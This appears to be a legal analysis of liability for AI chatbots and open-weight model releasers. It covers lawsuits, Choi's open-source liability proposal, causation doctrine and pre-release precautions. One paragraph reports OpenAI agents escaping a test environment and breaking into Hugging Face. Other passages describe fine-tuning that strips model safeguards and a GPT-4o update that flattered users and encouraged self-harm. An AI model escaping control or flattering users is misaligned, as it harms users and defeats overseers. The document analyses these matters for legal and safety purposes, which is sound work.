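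Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that free speech protected them, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The alleged defects included the lack of a proper age check.

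Judge Conway also refused to dismiss the product claims against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying a component. According to Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, the judge accepted as sufficient their allegations that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. This alleged involvement goes well beyond publishing weights for anyone to download. No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and AI Productivity notes that a settlement sets no precedent.

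A Missouri appeal court considered a similar issue in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a suit over the killing of a Lyft driver by people who had ordered a ride. The claimant alleged that the app's design put drivers at risk by letting passengers conceal who they were. The trial judge dismissed the product liability claim, but the appeal court revived it, holding that the claimant had alleged enough for the app to count as a product. As in Florida, the court decided only whether the suit could continue, and neither court found that the design was defective.

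### The courts that disagree about social media

Thousands of young people and their families have sued social media companies over features that allegedly made the platforms addictive. In late 2023, two judges in California reached different conclusions about whether those features were products.

In state court in Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that a social media platform is not a product and dismissed the strict liability claims, but she let the families proceed with their negligence claims. In federal court in Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined each alleged defect separately instead of deciding whether a whole platform is a product. Parental controls, for instance, resemble the child-proof cap on a medicine bottle, so a claim that they were defective could proceed as a product claim. She rejected some other claims because they would have made the companies liable for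 publishing other people's content.

The families did well under either approach. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a jury in the state case *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The claimant didn't need a ruling that a platform is a product. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge mostly rejected Meta's attempt to end a case by several states before trial. Meta then agreed to a child-safety settlement, which Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) puts at $18 billion.

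Claimants with a less direct injury have done worse. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. More trials on behalf of individual teenagers were being prepared in the state court, and California's Supreme Court has not yet decided whether platform features are products.

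### The suits against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco's state court in August 2025, raises the question of whether a general-purpose chatbot is a product. Adam Raine, aged 16, killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT over several months. His parents are suing for negligence and strict product liability. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

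In February 2026 a judge joined *Raine* with eleven other cases so that one court could manage them together. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), paused the cases, including any argument over whether the claims were legally valid, until a coordinating judge took over. Despite the order's title, the court has not accepted the claimants' view that ChatGPT is a product. The litigation could last for years. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more.

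One of the coordinated cases is especially relevant to bystanders because the victim, like the patients in Case B, had agreed to nothing. First County Bank is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son killed her after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. A separate suit in Florida concerns a mass shooting at a university. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The releaser in Case B could make the same argument more strongly, since it never sees what a downloader asks the model.

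States are suing too. Florida's June 2026 complaint has ten counts, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* identifies two as product liability claims. Eight more states filed suits in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly charge OpenAI with deception, for allegedly advertising ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it wasn't. The harms they describe include dangerous medical advice. This theory would be less useful against a releaser that published its weights "as is" and made no promises about safety, although a misleading model card could give a state some basis for a claim.

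California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, relies on different law again. It follows the July incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole community shares. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

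Neither of California's claims requires the court to decide whether a model is a product, so a victory for the state would leave that question open. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits and an order to change how OpenAI works. A court can use such an order to supervise a company's testing, but an order against the releaser would do little to remove a danger that came from weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

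### Suits over open-weight models

In all these cases, the defendant operated the service that allegedly caused the harm. No American court appears to have decided whether someone who releases an open-weight model is liable for a physical injury.

Releasers have been sued on other grounds. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copyright infringement. In 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation, partly over false accusations that he attributes to Gemma, an open-weight model. Google also offered Gemma through its own website at the time, so even that suit does not isolate the question of a releaser's liability for copies that others run.

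Claimants may prefer to sue a defendant closer to the harm. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. The sites used adapted versions of open image models, including Stable Diffusion, but the city did not sue the company that released it.

Some of the reasoning in the chatbot rulings would apply poorly to an open release. The objection that a chatbot is a service is weaker for a downloaded model, because the releaser finished the file before anyone received it, every downloader gets the same file, and nobody at the company does anything for a particular user. In those respects, model weights are more like a manufactured product than ChatGPT is.

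But the objection that a model is only information is stronger when the defendant released only the weights. Judge Conway could treat Character.AI as a product because the app had features separate from its words, such as the way it admitted children. A bare set of weights has no age check, parental controls or reporting button. In Case A, the patient could claim that the app firm's design was defective because the app never compared her question with her list of medicines. Her main complaint against the releaser is that the model tends to produce a false sentence about ibuprofen. A judge might call that a defect in how the releaser trained the model, or might compare it to a mistake in a book about mushrooms. Her lawyers would therefore plead negligence as well as product liability.

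## Does giving a model away free remove the duty of care?

Releasing a model for free can exempt the releaser from American product liability, which covers only commercial distribution. It doesn't remove the duty to take reasonable care, because negligence law has no general exception for gifts. Some supporters of open source think it should. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, sets out their arguments and answers them by looking at how American law treats donated food and blood.

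### When a free release counts as commercial

Even if a court decided that a model was a product, the patient in Case A would have to show that the releaser was in the business of selling or distributing products, but not that anyone paid. Under section 20(b) of the Third Restatement, commercial distributors include those who provide a product to promote its use or "some other commercial activity". A cosmetics company that hands out shampoo samples, for example, can still face product liability even though the samples were free.

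Ramakrishnan applies the section to a case where a developer openly releases a model without testing it properly, a teenager downloads a copy, and the model induces him to harm himself. If the developer released the model for commercial advantage, product liability arguably applies, though Ramakrishnan doesn't think the point is entirely clear. One such advantage is "commoditizing the complement", which means giving away what customers need alongside the product you sell. Nvidia's free models, for instance, give people a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. If the developer had no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply.

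Section 20(b) defines *commercial* distributors, which presumably excludes a student who publishes a weekend project. The wording leaves some room for argument, because anyone who publishes a model hopes people will use it, and the phrase about promoting a product's use could, on its own, cover the student too.

A large company would find it harder to deny a commercial motive. Meta once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. The largest companies need Meta's permission to use Llama 4, and The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* points out that Meta can refuse it "in its sole discretion". Keeping the right to turn away its biggest rivals suggests that Meta's motives are at least partly commercial.

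In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what model owners gain and lose by being open. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so they conclude that owners are mainly seeking longer-term benefits. This fits a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, because economic models of this kind usually assume that owners act for gain and would therefore treat generosity as an investment.

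Courts could avoid inquiring into motive by applying product liability to every release. Ramakrishnan warns against this because product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who built a free app on a model would be liable for the model's defects despite having no part in making it. Judges could then exempt hobbyists, but each new exemption would make the law less predictable.

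### Why negligence applies either way

The general duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on a sale or a commercial motive. If you lend a neighbour a ladder that you know has a cracked rung, charging nothing for it is not a defence.

Choi also cites section 406 of the Second Restatement, under which manufacturers that give away or lend their own goods in the course of business are as liable as if they had sold them. The section concerns physical goods, so a releaser would object that a file of weights isn't a physical good. That objection wouldn't help against the general duty of care, which covers conduct of every kind.

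The patient in Case A can therefore sue in negligence without finding out why the company published its model. She has to show that a reasonable company would have tested the model more thoroughly, disclosed the weakness or held the model back. The company can still argue that a free model benefits many people, and a jury may consider those benefits when deciding which precautions were reasonable.

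Judges sometimes decide on policy grounds that a whole class of defendants owes no duty, and a legislature can grant immunity. Supporters of open source would need one or the other.

### The arguments for sparing open source

**Charity.** Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a data compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers, as an unpaid hobby. If he had kept the code to himself, nobody would have had a claim against him. It seems ungrateful to let people who paid him nothing sue him over a flaw in the gift. He also probably has no insurance, and no company to pay the damages instead of him. Someone in his position might reasonably decide that the hobby isn't worth the risk.

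Programmers constantly reuse one another's free code, so it benefits far more people than those who wrote it. Choi cites an estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out that laboratories train even their proprietary AI models with open-source tools. In 2016 a programmer withdrew 17 lines of JavaScript from a public library and broke software across the internet. If fear of lawsuits led the maintainers of more important components to withdraw them, the damage would spread to companies uninvolved in any lawsuit.

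Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other as well as to run machines. Around 2000, several federal appeals courts accepted that the First Amendment covers the publication of code. The free-speech argument against liability is most persuasive for research. A scientist who publishes the code behind a paper lets others check the result, and might stop if they could be sued over a stranger's misuse of the code.

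### What the law does about other gifts

American charities once had the kind of immunity that the first argument supports. Massachusetts adopted charitable immunity in 1876, and by 1938 about forty states had it. The turning point was *President and Directors of Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942), in which a nurse hurt by a swinging door sued a charitable hospital. The federal appeals court in Washington saw no good reason to hold a charitable person liable for careless help while excusing a charitable institution. Most states later abandoned the immunity, partly because charities could buy liability insurance. Choi argues that an automatic exemption for open source would bring back this discredited doctrine.

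As the immunity disappeared, legislators worried that businesses would throw food away instead of donating it. California passed a law to protect food donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. Congress passed the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act in 1996, partly because Walmart had refused to donate for fear of being sued. None of these laws gave donors complete immunity. Some states removed only strict liability and kept liability for ordinary negligence, while others protected donors unless they knew, or should have known, that the food was harmful.

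Blood raised a different problem, because for years nobody could reliably detect hepatitis in it. In 1970 the Illinois Supreme Court held a hospital strictly liable for infected blood, as if it had sold bad food, but the state legislature overturned the decision. Nearly every state now has a "blood shield" law, which rules out strict liability but allows negligence claims. Patients usually sue the blood bank or hospital rather than the donor, who could rarely pay.

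The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, a federal law, limits the liability of individual volunteers at nonprofits but not that of the nonprofits themselves. Collin might not have qualified for this protection, since he had a hobby project and no organisation behind him.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can still be liable for |
|---|---|---|
| California food donation law | Food donors | Gross negligence or a wilful act |
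| Oregon food donation law | Food donors | Gross negligence, recklessness or intentional conduct |
| Bill Emerson Act | Food donors and nonprofit distributors acting in good faith | Gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
| State blood shield laws | Blood banks, hospitals and others who supply blood | Negligence, which most courts judge by professional standards |
| Volunteer Protection Act | Individual volunteers, but not their organisations | Gross negligence, recklessness, and wilful or criminal misconduct |

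These laws answer the argument from charity well, but the argument about the commons less well. Choi argues that food and blood are at least as valuable as code, and legislators still kept some liability for fault. The history of food donation also partly supports the other side, however. As of 2006, researchers had found no lawsuit against a food donor, before or after the 1996 Act. Walmart had held back because of a risk that hardly ever materialised, and open-source programmers might be just as cautious.

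Choi replies that open source already has plenty of free code, much of it poor, and too few skilled people to maintain it. One industry survey found that only 11 percent of open-source projects were actively maintained. Choi thinks some legal risk would discourage careless contributions and make the remaining work more professional. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence on how many good maintainers would also leave.

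Choi points out that most courts have given code only limited free-speech protection because it performs functions as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order barring a website from posting it. Model weights seem to have an even weaker claim to protection, since nobody can read an idea in them.

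This reply works better for ordinary software than for language models. A compression tool's function is to shrink files, and a court can judge how well it does so without judging any opinion. A language model's function is to write sentences, so a claim about what it does can easily become a claim about what it wrote. The sentence in Case A gave false and dangerous advice about medicines, which makes a sympathetic case for liability. A court might be more hesitant if a model had allegedly persuaded someone of a harmful political idea.

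### Choi's proposal

Choi would replace the assumed immunity with rules for three groups.

Donors of code would be liable only if the claimant proved more than ordinary carelessness. Choi considers two standards. Under a professional standard, as in medical malpractice, a court would compare the programmer's work with what competent programmers normally do, and a jury couldn't substitute its own idea of reasonable care. Under a gross negligence standard, the donor would be liable only for obviously unacceptable practices. Choi finds donated blood the closer comparison, which favours the professional standard, but accepts that legislators who want to encourage more free code might prefer gross negligence.

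**Hosts** such as GitHub, which Choi calls "code banks", would have their own duties, which might include verifying contributors' identities, scanning code for known vulnerabilities, and flagging projects that are close to being abandoned. Once a project became critical, a host might also have to make sure that more than one person maintained it. XZ Utils is an example of the risk. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan gained Collin's trust while other accounts pressed Collin to hand over control. Jia Tan then added a hidden way for an attacker to get in, which another programmer, Andres Freund, happened to notice before it spread widely. Choi thinks one large host could guard against this more cheaply than thousands of volunteers could.

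Academic researchers would have a safe harbour from liability if they published their code as part of genuine scientific work, preferably on a separate site meant only for research. The protection could end if companies began building the code into widely used products.

Choi says the same principles extend to open-weight models, but the article is about ordinary software and doesn't work out the details. In a later essay on AI, *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that liability shouldn't depend on openness at all. On this view, the long dispute over whether models like Llama count as "open source" has no bearing on whether their releasers took enough care.

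In Case A, a gross negligence rule would protect a releaser that tested poorly for drug interactions, but probably not one that found the weakness and deliberately left it out of the model card. The academic exception wouldn't help the company because it put a ready-to-run model on a general public host.

### Could hosts really be liable?

Section 230 is the main obstacle to the duties Choi proposes for hosts. Courts have allowed some claims about a platform's own design, as in *Lemmon v. Snap* and in a suit alleging that Zoom failed to secure its software against intruders. But Choi reports that, as of 2025, courts had mostly rejected claims that a platform should have verified its users' identities, which is the first duty he proposes. He hopes courts will treat a site that distributes working code more like a pharmacy, where asking for identification is normal, than a noticeboard, but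 he admits that the question is unsettled.

Another objection is constitutional, because the First Amendment gives some protection to anonymity. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state. Choi answers that the government has stronger reasons to trace people who contribute code to critical systems, and that GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, isn't a charity.

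Section 230 would probably also defeat a claim by the patient in Case A that the host should have taken the model down after complaints. Because section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, a duty to remove dangerous models would probably have to come from Congress.

Even if Congress acted, some of Choi's safeguards would help little with models. Checking identities would help to trace a criminal who uploaded a corrupted file, but everybody already knows who released the model in Case A. A scanner can search code for known flaws, but it can't find a bad answer about ibuprofen by examining a model's weights. The host would have to question a very large number of models on every subject that might matter.

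### Is a model release like a food donation?

The comparison with donations is most convincing for someone like Collin, who had little money, gained nothing commercially and couldn't know everywhere his code was running. A large company that publishes a frontier model, by contrast, can pay for testing and insurance, and it usually expects the release to help its business. It can't see what downloaders do either, but it knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found, which outsiders can often learn only from the company.

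Choi proposes a higher fault threshold for donors because their gifts are charitable. A company that releases a model to weaken a competitor isn't being charitable in that sense, so it is hard to see why it should benefit from the threshold. An ordinary negligence standard would be more appropriate. The Volunteer Protection Act already gives individuals more protection than organisations, and Choi himself says that profit-making hosts needn't have the same standard as individual donors.

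The professional standard also has a problem when only a few companies do the work, because they can keep the standard low if reasonable care means whatever the industry normally does. This happened in the blood industry, which didn't commonly remove hepatitis B from plasma until the early 1980s, although scientists had a cheap way to do it in the late 1960s. Some courts have since refused to treat normal practice as a complete defence. One federal appeals court noted in 1992 that an industry's practice may fall short of reasonable care, especially when the industry has only a handful of manufacturers. The most capable open-weight models also come from a small number of companies.

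Many releasers fall between Collin and Meta. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that open source looks like a gift economy but often depends on sponsors, employers and public subsidies. A programmer may maintain a library in the evenings and also be paid to work on it by a company that uses it. A university may release a model trained on computers that a cloud company donated. A rule based on motive would require courts to sort out these arrangements after an accident, when everyone involved has a reason to describe them favourably.

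### The reply from defenders of open models

Defenders of open models say the comparison with food and blood leaves out what society loses when companies stop publishing them. In comments to a federal agency, the digital rights group CDT (2024) warned that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. AI Frontiers argues that too much caution would leave users dependent on a few companies that charge for access. Open weights also have safety benefits. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers who study the inner workings of models generally need the weights, and that access through a company's programming interface isn't enough.

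Some defenders conclude that open developers should have lighter responsibilities. The advocacy group Public Knowledge proposed that developers of closed models bear greater responsibilities than those of open ones, according to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024). The think tank R Street and the Center for Data Innovation wanted the government to treat both alike. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) also favours equal standards, with a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research.

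Much of this debate concerns new regulation. The objections apply less directly to negligence law, which forbids no release and requires only reasonable care. But defenders of open release still have a good point about cost. Courts have made few decisions on how much testing is enough, so a releaser might spend a great deal on lawyers even if it won. Meta could afford that more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory. The developer of a closed model can also limit its exposure by switching the model off, while a releaser may face claims for as long as anyone keeps using a copy. Liability could therefore drive out small releasers first and leave open release to large companies, which have the weakest claim to be acting out of charity.

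A narrower exemption might avoid some of this. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt AI systems that are both non-commercial and fully open-source, while accepting that openness may make misuse more likely. The EU's new product liability law also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Wu's exemption would cover few of today's most capable models, because their developers usually withhold the training data and many publish for business reasons. It would not protect the company in Case A if the company released its model to win customers, but it might protect a university that published a similar model with all its data and code.

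## Is the releaser responsible when others modify or misuse the model?

A releaser that can't rely on its licence, or on having given the model away, will usually argue that someone else caused the harm. In Case A it can blame the app firm, which changed the model and chose to sell medical advice with it. In Case B it can blame the criminal. American courts sometimes accept these arguments, but they don't always have to choose one culprit. As *Acting with AI* (2026) points out, tort law has long had ways to divide liability among several parties. A claimant who defeats the releaser's arguments must still prove that the releaser's carelessness made a difference.

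### Parts and raw materials

American product liability law is more lenient towards the maker of a part than towards the maker of the finished product. Under the component-parts doctrine, set out in Section 5 of the Third Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the combination was defective. Otherwise, whoever assembled the product is responsible. For example, a company that makes sound bolts isn't liable if a customer's crane fails because it was built with too few of them.

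According to the official commentary, a basic raw material such as sand or gravel can't be defectively designed. A federal appeals court took a similar approach in 1996 when it rejected patients' claims against DuPont, which had sold Teflon to a company called Vitek. Vitek used the Teflon in jaw implants that broke up inside the patients, and later went bankrupt. DuPont had told Vitek that it made Teflon for industrial purposes and had not studied its use in implants.

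Case A looks similar because a large company supplies a general-purpose material, and a small firm that may be unable to pay for the consequences turns it into a medical product. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse or modification "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but he accepts part of the reasoning. A general-purpose model can do so many things that its developer can't foresee every modification, or easily insure against them all. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable if a university carelessly fine-tuned a model to diagnose rare diseases, unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

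California's Supreme Court also worried about insurance in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012). It refused to make the manufacturers of a warship's valves and pumps pay for a sailor's cancer when other companies had supplied the asbestos that harmed him. In a similar maritime case in 2019, the US Supreme Court was less favorable to manufacturers. It held that a manufacturer must warn users if its equipment requires a part that is likely to make the whole dangerous and it has no reason to think they know of the danger. This rule would seldom affect a releaser, since a model can run without a dangerous addition.

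The comparison with Teflon fails if the model was already faulty before the app firm modified it. Teflon is safe in many uses and became dangerous when Vitek used it in jaw implants. A model that wrongly approves ibuprofen for people on warfarin is likely to give the same bad advice in any product that passes the question to it. An open release makes the source of the error fairly easy to check, because the patient's expert can download the original weights and ask the model the patient's question many times, in different words. If the original usually answers correctly and the fine-tuned version doesn't, the firm probably introduced the error.

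An error in the original weights still wouldn't prove a defect. Every model makes mistakes, and a general-purpose model might reasonably be weak on drug interactions. Much could depend on how the releaser described the model. A company that advertises its model's scores on medical exams will find it harder to argue that the model is a raw material than DuPont did with Teflon.

### When someone removes the safeguards

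Section 402A of the Second Restatement imposes strict liability only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the machine's design, despite evidence that it knew about the hole. The releaser in Case B could argue that the criminal altered its model in much the same way.

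Later decisions limit this defence. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder might still have a duty to warn people about the danger of using it without its guard. The court had earlier allowed a claim about a forklift with a removable overhead guard to proceed, because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift to work without the guard. Courts in many other states ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the alteration.

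Releasers of open-weight models invite people to modify them, and some people remove the safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them harder. Given these findings, a releaser would struggle to argue that the alteration in Case B was unforeseeable.

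Downstream developers can also make a model more dangerous by accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a legitimate improvement may add an ability that others can use to cause harm. The downstream developer may know too little about the original model to notice, and the original developer can't predict every change. Williams and colleagues therefore want regulators to require original developers to guard against some modifications. They think clarifying how tort law applies downstream may not be enough by itself.

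### When a criminal causes the harm

Judges once tended to hold that a deliberate crime broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the victim's harm. Under Section 449 of the Second Restatement, the crime does not prevent liability if it is one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. A company that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed is careless largely because someone might steal them, so it can't avoid liability by blaming the thief.

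The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens died in October 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had mailed. His widow alleged that the anthrax came from a government laboratory with poor security. The court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to take reasonable care against its theft and criminal use. It decided only that this duty existed if her allegations were true. The government later settled for $2.5 million.

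The patients in Case B could argue that deliberately giving the model to everyone was worse than leaving a door unlocked. The releaser's best answer is that programmers use its model every day, whereas anthrax has hardly any innocent uses outside a laboratory.

Courts have accepted a similar answer for guns. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the connection between a manufacturer and any particular criminal was so remote. Congress went further in 2005 and barred most suits against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse. The statute makes exceptions, including for a seller that supplies a gun to someone the seller should know is likely to misuse it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the statute to reject Mexico's suit against American gun companies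 over weapons that traffickers had taken to drug cartels. Judges have also ruled that car dealers needn't check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

No comparable federal statute protects AI developers. Open releases also usually lack the controls that apply to gun sales. A licensed gun dealer must arrange a background check and keep a record of the sale, while a public host typically lets people download a model without asking what they want it for.

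The outcome in Case B would depend heavily on what the model could do. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into databases. It would be unreasonable to hold the developer liable merely for publishing that model. Releasing a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself calls for more caution and a stronger reason. The patients therefore need evidence that the model did something unusually dangerous, because helping the criminal write ordinary code probably wouldn't be enough. A jury could also consider that the same abilities help hospitals find and repair their own security holes.

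### Did the carelessness make a difference?

In negligence, the claimant must show that the careless aspect of the release caused the harm, not just that the model was involved. Suppose the company in Case A never tested its model on drug interactions. The patient has to show that a test would probably have found the error, and that the company would then have corrected it, disclosed it or held the model back.

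The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the requirement to prove causation will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace an error through a model's internals. He favours strict liability instead. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed this requirement when it would leave a whole class of deserving claimants without compensation.

His main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A doctor at a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the extra dose, and not the drug itself, had made her ill. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. The patient in Case A could argue that companies should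 test for bad medical advice because it injures people, and that bad medical advice injured her.

Many courts also presume that people would have followed an adequate warning (the "heeding presumption"). This would help a plaintiff if the company knew about the weakness and left it out of the model card. However, the warning would have gone to the app firm, so the company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the firm never read the card.

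The patients in Case B may not even be able to prove which model the criminal used, because the releaser of an open model, unlike a company that runs a closed one, can't keep logs of its use. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives developers a reason to prefer open release, which is riskier.

The patients could respond by citing *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a California case in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that its failure hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The patients could argue that a company that chose an untraceable form of release should bear the uncertainty too. This argument would be ambitious, since the motel had broken a safety law and open release is lawful. The patients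 would also need some evidence that this particular model was involved.

Victims who can't identify the model used to harm them couldn't easily solve that problem by suing every releaser. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy, recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. But those manufacturers had used the same formula, whereas AI models differ in what they can do, and download counts don't show how often criminals use each one.

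### Could the criminal have used another model?

If several open models could have done the same job, the releaser can argue that its own release changed nothing because the criminal would otherwise have downloaded a competitor's model. It can argue this even if the police find its model on the criminal's laptop.

If a releaser could avoid liability by showing that the criminal could have used an equivalent model, every releaser could make the same argument. With five such models, each company could point to the other four and none would have to pay. Courts have rejected a similar result. In 1920 Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a railway could be liable when its fire merged with another and burned the claimant's property, even if the other fire would have done so alone. The comparison isn't exact, because both fires reached the property, whereas the criminal used only one model. No American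 court appears to have settled the question for AI.

In practice, the facts might decide whether a releaser can argue that the attacker could have used another model. That model must have been available at the time of the attack and good enough for it. The releaser of the most capable open model can't make this argument until others catch up, while a company whose model only matches existing ones can make it from the day of release.

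The argument is weaker in Case A because a competitor's model might have given the patient the right answer. The releaser would have to show that the firm would probably have picked another model with the same fault.

### What can a careful releaser do beforehand?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The releaser of an open model can publish a warning later, but it has to take most of its precautions before release.

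Reasonable care may also require not releasing the model at all. Weil argues that negligence law covers how carefully a company does something, not whether it should do it. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for marketing a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly find a releaser negligent if no available precaution made the model's release reasonably safe.

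One precaution is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged documents, and in some versions a small classifier then selected which of those to keep. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage.

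The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats but did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. Further training largely failed to restore the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, so a company would have difficulty arguing that it was too expensive.

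A releaser's lawyers would mention the study's limits. The researchers tested small models that had not been trained as chatbots, mostly using multiple-choice questions. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and no defence in the study withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much for an attacker who already has the equipment, although suitable training material might cost tens of thousands of dollars to assemble.

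Filtering may also be unsuitable for Cases A and B. Much of the knowledge needed to attack a network is also needed to defend one, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can separate the two. In Case A, the model needed more information about medicines, whereas filtering removes information.

OpenAI tried another precaution before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing. Until then, companies had usually tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests in its published form.

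The altered copies of gpt-oss refused almost no requests. In biology, they were generally better than the leading open models of the time, though often only slightly. They did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of the company's own tests and about as well on a set of outside tests. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and the copies completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the existing risk.

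This kind of test is more useful to a court than a refusal test, because it measures what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. A claimant could ask why another well-funded releaser hadn't run one. The comparison with other open models is less reassuring. It probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same dangerous training. But they also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one improved only slightly on the last, in which case every company could truthfully say that its own model added little.

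GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox show that the cybersecurity results are also out of date, so a company releasing a strong model in late 2026 would need to rerun the tests.

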